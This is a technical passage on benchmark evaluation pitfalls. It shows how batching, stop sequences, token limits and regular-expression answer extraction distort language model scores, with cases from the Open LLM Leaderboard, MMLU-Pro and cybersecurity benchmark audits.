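The two studies therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. The tweet study used short texts and few labels, while most of Hilbig's worst failures came from tasks with long instructions. His benchmark includes two tasks from the same collection of tweets, and neither appears in his list of failure rates of 5% or more. The average shows that batching usually works, but someone running a single benchmark needs the failure rate for their model on that task.

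A stronger model does not necessarily fail less often. In Hilbig's trial of OpenAI models, gpt-5.5 reached a failure rate of 5% or more in 11 of 20 combinations of task and batch size, compared with 4 of 20 for the much cheaper gpt-5.4-nano. Larger batches did not always fail more often either. When Hilbig increased the batch from 10 to 20 items per prompt, gpt-5.5's failure rate rose from 26% to 48% on political advertisements but fell from 68% to 40% on protest stories.

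Strict validation can turn a few invalid answers into a large loss of items. If each answer has a 1% chance of being invalid and the harness rejects any reply that contains an invalid answer, it will lose 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of items with ten per prompt, and 39.5% with fifty. Some of the rejected replies may be malformed JSON (a structured text format) that a later step could repair.

### A complete table that may still be shifted

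In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of 790 medical references belonged in a systematic review, a structured survey of the research on a question. The models received between 1 and 790 references per prompt and answered in a numbered table. If a table had the wrong number of rows, the program retried up to three times. Every model produced valid tables at up to 200 references. GPT-5 failed at 400, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at 790.

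With 400 references, GPT-5 mini still returned valid tables, but its sensitivity (the share of relevant references it included) fell to 0.48, from 0.88 with 200. Its specificity (the share of irrelevant references it excluded) fell only to 0.92. The model may have judged the references less accurately, or it may have matched its answers to the wrong references.

A rough calculation shows that the second explanation would fit. An answer that belonged to another reference would be "include" about 13% of the time, whether or not the current reference was relevant. If half of the answers were misplaced in this way, sensitivity would be about 0.50, the average of 0.13 and the earlier 0.88. The same calculation gives a specificity of about 0.92. Both are close to the measured values. Guessing on half of the references would produce the same figures, so this does not prove a shift, but a row count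 could not have ruled one out.

Accuracy would be a poor warning sign here, because only 93 of the 790 references were relevant. If every answer were correct but attached to the wrong reference, accuracy would still be about 79%, because "exclude" is the correct answer for most references, but sensitivity would be only about 12%.

### When the answers themselves change

Batching can change a model's decisions even when each answer is matched to the right item. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models screen 6,642 studies for five software-engineering reviews, first individually and then in batches of 20. Each answer included the study's identifier, and the final data contained no invalid decisions. Batching still changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3% to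 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

Hida and colleagues did not repeat the calls to measure ordinary randomness directly, but randomness is unlikely to explain most of Llama's changes. None of Llama's 6,642 decisions changed when they added a sentence to the batched prompt stating how common relevant studies were.

An overall score can hide such changes or even improve because of them. In a review where 3.5% of the studies were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, from 0.37 to 0.46. Llama newly included 29 relevant studies and 72 irrelevant ones, and dropped 13 relevant studies that it had included when it saw them individually. In total, 85 decisions became wrong and only 29 became right, so accuracy fell by 2.7 points. F2 rose because the net gain of 16 relevant studies counted for more than the 72 new false alarms.

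In the four reviews where relevant studies were a minority, batching made Llama include more studies. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, it included far fewer. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend towards including a middling share of each batch. Only one review was balanced, so this remains a guess.

Batching can change how models compare on harder problems. Pan and colleagues tested 34 models on seven benchmarks and placed each question once in every position of the prompt, so that no question benefited from always coming first. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 96% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with or without batching. Its accuracy on AIME24 fell from 81.7% with one problem per prompt to an average of 52.5% with two to five. Two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.0% and 94.6% on MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, with one problem per prompt,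 but averaged 66.8% and 89.0% with several.

Batching can also help. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that batching shortened the reasoning of models that otherwise repeated themselves. In one example, when asked a single question, DeepSeek-R1 got the right letters but put a space between them, so an exact-match grader marked the answer wrong. In a batch of similar questions, it used the expected format. An evaluator who tests an old model one item at a time and a new one in batches may therefore mistake the effect of batching for an improvement or decline in the model.

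### Checks for a batched run

The harness should give every item an identifier and require the model to repeat it with the answer. *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses labels such as "text1". Arbitrary codes are probably safer than consecutive numbers, because a model that skips an item can still number its answers in sequence and so put later answers under the wrong numbers.

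The harness can then compare the identifiers it sent with those it received to find any that are missing, appear twice or were never sent. It should also count the answers and check that every label is in the allowed set.

*Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), a study of writing feedback in schools, applied all these checks when it used models to label sentences in batches of 30. Each reply had to contain the right number of rows, with identifiers in the same order as in the prompt and labels from a fixed set. The program saved a batch only after it passed. At the end of the run, it compared the identifiers in the results file with the full list and resent the missing sentences. If a batch kept failing, the program split it into smaller ones, down to a single sentence. It logged any sentence that still failed and skipped it in later rounds, so an evaluator who copies this method needs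 to count the logged sentences as well as the missing identifiers.

If stored replies have no identifiers, the evaluator can test for a shift by moving the answers along one place and scoring them again. In the example of 50 items, accuracy after the skip would rise from about 25% to 90%. It is better to use this test to find damaged batches and rerun them, because keeping whichever alignment scores highest would favour the model.

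None of these checks can detect a decision that changed because the model saw other items in the same prompt. To find such changes, Hida and colleagues recommend running a sample of the items individually and comparing the answers with the batched ones before relying on the batched run.

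## Answers cut off by stop sequences and length limits

A reply can have the right identifier and still break off before its answer. A model writes one token at a time and normally ends by producing a special end marker, but the harness can end the reply sooner with a stop sequence or an output-token limit. A stop sequence is a string, such as a line break or "Question:", that halts generation as soon as the model writes it. An output-token limit does so after a fixed number of tokens.

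Many benchmarks show the model a few worked examples before the real question, and some models answer the question and then invent another one in the same format. A stop sequence is meant to cut off the invented question, and a length limit keeps a runaway reply from wasting time and money. Either setting can cut off the reply too early if the model writes the stop string, or reaches the limit, before it has given its answer.

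Most interfaces return a stop reason with each reply. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, "end_turn" means that the model finished by itself, "max_tokens" that it reached the limit, and "stop_sequence" that it wrote a stop string, which a second field identifies. Other values cover refusals and replies that filled the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. All of these come with successful responses, so a harness that logs only errors will miss them.

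In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and changed only the length limit.

| Limit (tokens) | Replies that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the replies finished, yet 51.55% were marked correct. At least a tenth of all replies were therefore cut off but still marked correct, presumably because the model had already written the right number.

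### When reasoning uses the whole allowance

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and it counts towards the length limit. In another run, Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and kept the limit at 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and the answer had a length of zero. Accuracy was 8.4%. A reader who compared this with the 51.55% scored without reasoning could conclude that reasoning makes the model worse at arithmetic.

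Some providers hide the reasoning, so the evaluator sees only an empty reply. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards the limit and charges for it. A reply that reaches the limit gets the status "incomplete". Models sometimes reach the limit before producing any visible text, as DeepSeek did in MANGO Arena. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Evaluators often set a much lower limit because, as Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, they copy it from a set-up for models that do not reason.

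In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning used about 6,066 tokens per reply, 16 times as many as the ordinary Phi-4. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut its accuracy from 72.2% to 53.5%, while the accuracy of models without long reasoning stayed fairly stable. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found a larger difference between models on GPQA-Diamond in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026). With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B ran out on 59.7% of the questions and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted those replies as wrong, so Qwen could score at most 40.3%.

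A length limit can also distort the results of a single model. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 a binary addition task at increasing sizes. Depending on the input format, 3% to 25% of its replies ran out of tokens, most often at intermediate sizes. As a result, accuracy in three of the four formats did not fall steadily as the problems grew. Leaving out the unfinished replies would have raised accuracy at those sizes by up to 58 percentage points.

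### DROP and the full stop

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, added DROP to its public leaderboard. In DROP, a model reads a paragraph of text and answers questions that require some counting, sorting or arithmetic. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that the overwhelming majority of models scored below 10 out of 100, and that for most of them the score had little relation to their results on other benchmarks.

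The first fault was in how the scorer handled numbers. To make "10" match "10.0", the scorer splits the text at spaces, but not at line breaks, and converts every piece that is a number into a standard form. In the post's example, the right answer was 10, and the model wrote 10, two line breaks and then "Passage:", the start of an invented next question. The scorer treated "10", the line breaks and "Passage" as one piece, which is not a number, so it did not convert it. The reference answer became "10.0". A later step separated the words, but "10" did not match "10.0", and the correct reply scored zero.

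Fixing the numbers would not have raised this reply's score much. The reply contained seven different words and numbers, of which one was right, so its precision was 1/7 and its recall 1. That gives an F1 of 2 × (1/7) / (1/7 + 1), or 25 out of 100.

The reply was so long because the harness used a full stop as its stop sequence. A model that followed the format of the worked examples gave its answer, started a new passage and stopped only at the end of its first sentence. Good models that wrote long replies therefore scored lower. The same full stop also ended some replies too early. It cut 12.25 to 12, for example, and no model got any decimal answer right.

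Hugging Face first tried cutting every stored reply at the first line break and recomputing the scores, which then agreed well with the models' other results. This removed the invented passages but could not restore digits that the models had never written. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the reply began correctly. Of the other replies, 40% ended in a number that the full stop might have cut short. Together these make up 46% of all replies. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to re-run more than half, apparently because it also counted replies spoiled by the number fault, although a corrected scorer could have handled those without new replies.

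The leaderboard's last full update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. The harness had also followed the benchmark's official code very closely, so the scoring needed a new version before a re-run made sense. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

### GSM8K and the colon

The leaderboard's version of GSM8K ended a model's reply at "Question:", "Question" or a plain colon. Llama 3 models sometimes write a colon in the middle of their working, so their replies could be cut off before the answer. In a post on the leaderboard's discussion page, *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, ArkaAbacus gives an example where the whole reply was "First, find out how many jello cups Greg needs", because the next character was a colon.

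Without the colon rule, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score rose from 85.8% to 90.9%. Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a version fine-tuned by the poster's company, Abacus.AI, rose from 67.8% to 88.9%. The gap between the two models shrank from 18 points to 2. Abacus.AI had an interest in the result, but its explanation is easy to check against the replies, and Hugging Face said it already knew of the problem.

Hugging Face nevertheless kept the rule for the time being. It had frozen the harness a year earlier so that every model would have the same set-up. That set-up helped a model on some tasks and hurt it on others, so Hugging Face thought the overall ranking should be fair. This is a reasonable argument against changing a leaderboard halfway through. But stopping at the colon lowered one model's score by 5 points and another's by 21, and a verbose model won't necessarily regain those points on other tasks.

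Hugging Face later introduced the second version of the leaderboard in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, and wrote there that using the colon as a stop sequence had "unfairly pushed down the performance of many verbose models". Some models, mostly from the Chinese developer 01.AI, had scored 0 on GSM8K but did well on the harder mathematics test that replaced it. For the new version, the team spent a couple of weeks checking task code and model replies by hand, and loosened stop rules that were too strict.

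### RedSage-Bench and the line break

RedSage-Bench has 30,000 questions in five tasks and is the largest of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited. Its released code stops generation at the first line break, which doesn't affect a model that replies with a single letter. But Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning contains a line break. Generation stopped there, the harness stored an empty reply, and the model scored 0.0% on all five tasks.

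The auditors removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and stripped out the reasoning before extracting the answer. Qwen3.6's average score then rose from zero to 85.9%, with gains of 81.4 to 90.1 points per task. One worked example in the paper presents the stop sequence as the only difference between the two runs, but the main text lists all three changes, so the gain is best credited to all three. The stop sequence is enough to explain the zero, since it left nothing to extract. Removing it alone might have recovered less, because a tight token limit could still have cut the reasoning short and the extractor could have taken a letter from the middle of it.

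As with SecEval, a partial failure would be harder to notice than a score near zero. For instance, a model that reasons only about the harder questions would lose marks only on those.

### Finding replies that ended early

For every reply, the harness should store the stop reason, the number of output tokens (including hidden ones) and the text. The evaluator can then check each model's replies separately for these patterns, because a total over ten models could hide a fault like Qwen3.6's.

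| Stop reason | Output tokens | Visible text | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | At the limit | None | Reasoning used the whole allowance |
| Limit | At the limit | Breaks off | Reply too long for the limit |
| Stop sequence | Below the limit | None, or breaks off | The model wrote the stop string too early |
| Normal end | Two or three | None | The model considered its turn finished, typically after a tool result |
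| None | None | None, or an error message | Failed request, as with SecEval on Azure |

The clearest sign of a tight limit is that many replies have exactly the same length. When *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) limited Qwen3-4B to 2,048 tokens, 93.3% of its replies hit the limit and the average length was 2,018 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Identical lengths can also reveal a limit that nobody chose. In the forum post *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer who kept getting no visible text noticed that the output was always exactly 2,048 tokens, which turned out to be a default. If many replies stop at the same length below the limit the harness requested, the provider may be enforcing a lower one, as Epoch AI found with some providers.

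Stop reasons alone are not quite enough to identify replies that were cut off. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, another forum user set a limit of 200 tokens and got back an unfinished reply marked as complete. That is a single report, but it is easy to check for the problem by comparing reply lengths with the limit. Some interfaces also return the same value, "stop", for a normal ending and for a stop sequence, so the stored text has to be checked. If thousands of replies contain not one colon or line break, a stop sequence is probably ending some of them, and the last few words of a sample will show whether it cut off anything important.

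An evaluator can confirm the fault by rerunning a sample of items with a higher limit. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) raised the limit to 24,287 tokens for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and on one task the share of unfinished replies fell from 95.7% to 8.1%. The pass rate for the remaining unfinished replies was 28 percentage points lower than for the finished ones. That gap does not show how many replies failed because of the limit, since the hardest questions tend to get the longest replies.

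Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate set of items until almost no replies reach it and the score stops rising. Going beyond that point takes little extra compute. When Verma quadrupled the limit on GSM8K from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average reply grew by only 1%. Seven of the 1,319 final answers changed, and none went from wrong to right.

### When the limit is part of the test

A model that needs 30,000 tokens where another needs 500 is worse for users, who pay for the tokens and wait for them. Guedes de Souza and Panisson distinguish the ability to answer given enough tokens from the ability to answer within a token limit, and consider both legitimate to measure. The choice of measure can change which model comes first. On MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with about 71% when unfinished replies counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7% on the problems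 that all four tested models finished. The second comparison is biased because the problems that every model finishes tend to be easier.

Some models would not finish under any reasonable limit. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven small open models 32,000 tokens per programming task. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the replies reached the limit while still reasoning and contained no answer. Of these, 94% looped, repeating the same passage at least three times. A higher limit would rarely help a looping model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the limit for a small DeepSeek model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and found about as many unfinished replies.

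It seems right to count a reply against the model if it is still looping at 32,000 tokens, even though the harness records the same stop reason for a good reply cut off at 256. But the model may be able to solve the problem and fail only to stop. When Twist and colleagues forced models to end their reasoning early and answer, CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 points with a suitable cut-off. An evaluator can search the unfinished replies for loops before deciding whether a higher limit is worth the extra compute.

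Cost does not justify a badly chosen stop sequence. A colon in a model's working costs the user no more than any other token, but the GSM8K rule penalised models for using one.

A score obtained under a length limit should be reported with that limit, as in "71% within 4,096 tokens". Verma asks evaluators to report each accuracy figure with the limit, the distribution of reply lengths, the share of replies that reached the limit, and the stop conditions. Evaluators should also state whether hidden reasoning counts toward the limit and how the harness scores an unfinished reply. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports the share of replies that reached the limit for each model. It keeps these replies in the denominator, and they can still count as correct if they contain an extractable answer.

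Without these details, published scores are hard to compare. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers of open reasoning models used for the same competition mathematics test, with length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Even the same limit is only roughly equivalent across model families, because each family divides text into tokens differently.

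## Extracting answers with regular expressions

A model can finish its reply and state the right answer plainly, but still lose the point if the extractor doesn't find that answer. Most harnesses search for it with a regular expression, which takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same text. But a regular expression matches only the pattern it specifies, so one unexpected character can make it miss the answer.

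### One pattern, six replies

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Its evaluation script searches each reply for this pattern:

`answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`

- `answer is` matches exactly those words, and a single space must follow them.
- `\(?` matches an opening bracket if there is one. The backslash marks it as an ordinary bracket, and the question mark makes it optional.
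- `([A-J])` matches one capital letter from A to J. The plain brackets mark this letter as the part to keep.
- `\)?` matches a closing bracket if there is one.

Suppose the right answer is C and six replies all choose it.

| Reply | Extracted answer |
|---|---|
| `The answer is (C).` | C |
| `The answer is **C**.` | none |
| `The answer is $\boxed{C}$.` | none |
| `The answer is: C` | none |
| `Option C is correct.` | none |
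| `The answer is Barium, option C.` | B |

Only the first reply gets its point. In the next three, something comes between "is" and the letter: Markdown's asterisks for bold type, the LaTeX code for a boxed answer, or a colon. "Option C is correct" doesn't contain the words "answer is". The last reply contains them, but the pattern doesn't require the letter to stand alone, so it captures the B of "Barium".

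MMLU-Pro's script tries looser patterns when this one finds nothing. They might recover the four missed answers, but they wouldn't correct the barium reply, because the first pattern already matches a letter there and the script doesn't run the others.

### Two kinds of error

An extractor can miss a right answer, or it can accept a string that the model did not give as its answer. A miss lowers the score if the harness counts unreadable replies as wrong. Accepting the wrong string usually lowers the score too, but sometimes earns a point by luck. If a model had answered "The answer is Copper, option F", the pattern would have captured C, and the harness would have marked a wrong answer as right.

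Loosening a pattern to reduce misses tends to make it extract more wrong strings. Suppose a model answers 80% of a four-option test correctly, and the extractor misses a random tenth of the model's replies. The score is 72%. A looser extractor that picks an arbitrary letter from each missed reply will be right about a quarter of the time, which raises the score to 74.5%. The log then shows no parse failures, but the score is 5.5 points too low.

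Something like this may have happened to GPT-OSS on RedSage-Bench. When Berriche and colleagues scored the same stored replies in three ways, two strict rules each gave 0.1% and a regular expression gave 25.5%. Random guessing among four options would earn 25%. With new prompts, new replies and a different extractor, the model averaged about 85%.

### First match, last match or final line

Long replies often contain several strings that fit the pattern, so the harness needs a rule for choosing one.

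Taking the first match works when a model gives its answer and then explains it. It fails when the model revises its answer, as in "the answer is (B)... no, the answer is (C)", or repeats the options before answering. On one task from SECURE, another of the audited cybersecurity benchmarks, the model Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the options on 950 of 1,072 questions. In the example Berriche and colleagues print, the model first copied out all the options, so the extractor recorded A, the first option.

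The auditors estimate that this put Primus-Merged 48 points behind comparable models. They got the figure by comparing its score with other models' scores, not from a controlled test, and they had to write their own extractor because SECURE has no published one. The size is still plausible, because the model's average over three SECURE tasks rose from 25.8% to 79.7% under the auditors' standard pipeline, which changed several other settings as well as the extractor.

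Taking the last match works when a reply revises an earlier answer but fails when the model keeps writing after its answer. It also depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to D. In one reply, the rule picked up a C that was a unit of measurement in an option's text. The printed pattern also requires a character after the letter, so if a reply ends with "Answer: C" and no full stop or line break, the rule skips that C and takes an earlier standalone letter, if there is one.

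An extractor that reads only the final line ignores stray letters in the reasoning, but it misses the answer if even one sentence follows it. Two of the audited benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, ask models to rate software vulnerabilities with a CVSS vector, a coded string that begins "CVSS:3.1/". CTI-Bench's prompt asks for the vector on the last line, but its extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the reply. AthenaBench's extractor reads only the last line. In one reply, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then wrote unrelated text about a course unit. CTI-Bench's extractor found the vector, but AthenaBench's found nothing.

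Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same 10,000 replies to CTI-Bench, 1,000 from each of ten models. At least one rule found a vector in 7,142 replies, and the two rules gave different results in 30.4% of these. The disagreement rate over all 10,000 replies is lower, at 21.7%, because the rules count as agreeing when neither finds a vector. The rate was 0.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 52.8% for Qwen3.6, 60.6% for GPT-OSS and 96.5% for Primus-Merged. An evaluator who tested the extractor only on the two proprietary models would have missed the problem.

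The harness also needs a rule for how much of the reply has to match. RedSage-Bench's code computes three scores from the same replies and does not indicate which is official. Exact match requires the reply to be the right answer and nothing else, prefix match requires the reply only to begin with it, and the third score uses a regular expression.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regular expression |
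|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

Primus-Merged usually gave the right letter followed by prose, so Foundation-Sec beats it by almost 79 points under exact match. Under prefix match, Foundation-Sec loses to it by 1 point. Even RedSage-Qwen3, developed by the benchmark's creators, would score 10.8% under the strictest rule.

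### Math-Verify and the 3,751 models

Mathematical answers are harder to extract than letters because they can take almost any form. Hugging Face's leaderboard used MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult problems, and showed each model five worked examples that ended "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The harness searched for that wording, used the Python algebra library SymPy to convert the answer to a symbolic expression, and compared it with the reference.

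In *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*, forum user invalid-access (2024) asked why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72 on the MATH Level 5 problems, and another user suspected a parsing error. Hugging Face noticed the fault when Qwen models scored far below their developers' figures. It wrote a tool, Math-Verify, and used it to re-evaluate all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard.

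Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that rescoring credited models with 61 more correct answers on average, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box that the old harness could not parse. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

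The old harness had faults at three separate steps.

| Step | Model's answer | What the old harness did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars` | Found no answer |
| Extraction | `So it's \frac{1}{9}` | Found no answer |
| Symbolic parsing | The equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read it as 0 |
| Symbolic parsing | 100% | Could not convert it |
| Comparison | 0.333333, where the reference is 1/3 | Marked it wrong |
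| Comparison | k = 1, where the reference is 1 | Marked it wrong |

A better search pattern would have fixed only the extraction faults. The model that gave the equation used the required sentence word for word, but lost the point because SymPy could not handle the equation. Hugging Face does not say how much of the 4.66-point gain came from each of the three steps. But it attributes the largest gains, in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), to better handling of sets and matrices, so parsing and comparison must have contributed a good deal.

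Hugging Face does not report how often Math-Verify accepts a wrong answer. Treating 0.333333 as equal to 1/3 requires some tolerance for rounding, which can also let through wrong answers close to the correct value. Such errors are unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's gain, since the old harness could not read boxed answers. Checking a sample of the newly credited answers by hand would still be worthwhile.

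### Parse-failure rates by model and benchmark

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It tested 36 open models on 15 benchmarks, telling each model to reason freely and then conclude with "Final answer:" and its answer. The table shows the percentage of replies in which a regular expression found no answer, for some of the models and benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA, MATH-Hard is a subset of the full MATH dataset, and CoQA contains questions about passages of text.

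| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | CoQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 69.9 | 83.0 | 41.4 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3 3B | 21.8 | 47.4 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 16.1 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 17.4 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
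| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Larger models generally followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B was far worse at following it on mathematics than the 3B and 8B versions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had another language model judge every reply, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212. Judged this way, parse failures lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 71.5 points on MATH and by 24.2 on GSM8K, so nearly all of its unreadable GSM8K replies were right.

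Some of the other failures probably have a different cause. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, which may be why failure rates were so high on the hardest problems. On AIME24, half of Qwen-3 32B's replies were unreadable, compared with 0.6% on GSM8K.

A low parse-failure rate does not show that the extractor works. Qwen-3 32B had a parse-failure rate of 0.1% on MMLU, yet its score was 27.9 points too low. Almost all of the loss came after extraction, when the harness compared the extracted string with the reference. The pattern captured everything after "Final answer:" up to the end of the line, and for multiple choice the harness required an exact match. The harness would have counted a reply ending "Final answer: C) Barium" as readable but wrong, which is the most likely explanation for Qwen's loss. Averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the fault moved Qwen-3 32B down almost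 18 places among the 36 models and Gemma-3 4B up 6.

A pattern that captured only the letter might have avoided much of this, so the figures describe a plain extractor, not the best possible one. But a better tool did not always help. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared mathematical answers with Math-Verify, and Gemma-3 27B still lost 27 points on MATH at the comparison step. Another model ended a reply with "Final answer:" and a boxed 45, as requested, but the harness marked it wrong even though the reference was 45. Hugging Face had described its own parsing and comparison problems as "completely fixed". The difference may lie in how the two harnesses passed text to Math-Verify, a step that an evaluator can get wrong as easily as the pattern itself.

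### Agreement with human readers

People rarely disagree about which option a reply has chosen. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four annotators read 1,000 replies from eight small models and record the intended answer, or note that there was none. They compared these readings with the output of 18 regular expressions, which the harness tried in order until one matched. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, multiplied here by 100, so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

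| Prompt | Patterns and annotators | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 90.7 | 98.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning requested | 84.3 | 97.0 |
| Answer format requested | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Worked examples supplied | 97.3 | 100.0 |

When the prompt asked for a specific answer format, the patterns extracted answers almost as well as a person. They did much worse when the model reasoned step by step, although human readers still had little trouble. Molfese and colleagues had tuned the patterns to a sample of the models' replies, so patterns borrowed from another project would probably agree less with human annotators. A second model trained to extract answers came closer to the annotators on average, scoring 95.3 against 92.5 for the patterns, but it has faults too.

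Some replies contradict themselves. One model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". Other replies paired one option's letter with another option's text. The annotators marked such replies as having no valid answer, but a regular expression will return a letter for them, and that letter may be scored as correct.

On multiple-choice tests, evaluators can avoid extraction by checking which option letter the model gives the highest probability as its next token. This method leaves no room for reasoning, and when Molfese and colleagues requested no answer format, its agreement with the annotators' reading of the written replies was only 74.7. Switching to it can also reverse the ranking of two models. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and Gemma-4 45.7% from their written replies, but Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and Gemma-4 86.6%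 from probabilities.

### Reasoning models

When a model reasons at length before answering, a regular expression has more chances to match the wrong text. Jo and colleagues tested five open reasoning models with several extraction rules. The table shows the MMLU-Pro scores of two models from the same family.

| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrases such as "The answer is" | 15.3% | 15.7% | −0.4 |
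| Letters in brackets near the end | 47.2% | 47.1% | 0.1 |
| Last capital letter that stands alone | 66.8% | 62.0% | 4.8 |
| Wider set of phrases, such as "X is the correct answer" | 68.4% | 64.2% | 4.2 |
| EleutherAI harness's own rule for MMLU-Pro | 72.1% | 64.6% | 7.5 |

The larger model looks slightly worse or clearly better than the smaller one, depending on the rule. On the original MMLU, the exact-phrase rule ranked Qwen3-8B first among the three Qwen models, and the wider set of phrases ranked it last. Telling the models what format to use did not solve the problem. When Jo and colleagues added the instruction that Qwen's developers recommend for multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B scored 52.6% on MMLU-Pro, well below the scores from the best rules in the table.

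Extraction is difficult partly because the reasoning contains answers too. In one reply from Qwen3-32B, the wider set of phrases matched a tentative answer in the reasoning and missed the final one, which was in a LaTeX box. Berriche and colleagues remove the reasoning before extracting the answer, which prevents this error if the reasoning has a clear end marker. Questions that ask which statement is *not* correct cause a similar problem, because the model may write "B is correct" while ruling B out.

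Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies never finished their reasoning, usually because the model was repeating itself. These replies show the trade-off between the two kinds of error. For each model, Jo and colleagues used the rule that worked best on its replies overall.

| Model | Rule searches for | Right | Wrong | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Phrases | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% |
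| R1-Qwen3-8B | Phrases | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Capital letters | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | Capital letters | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% |

The phrase rules often matched nothing. The letter rules nearly always matched a letter, but for R1-Llama-8B the result was hardly better than guessing among four options. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules because the models also differ, but it suggests that a letter taken from unfinished reasoning is often not an answer.

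### Should the format count?

There is a reasonable case for the strict extractor, because a model that does not answer in the requested format has failed to follow an instruction. Every model received the same instructions, and a model that can solve olympiad problems should be able to write "The answer is (C)". Software that uses a model's output also has no human reader to interpret an unclear answer.

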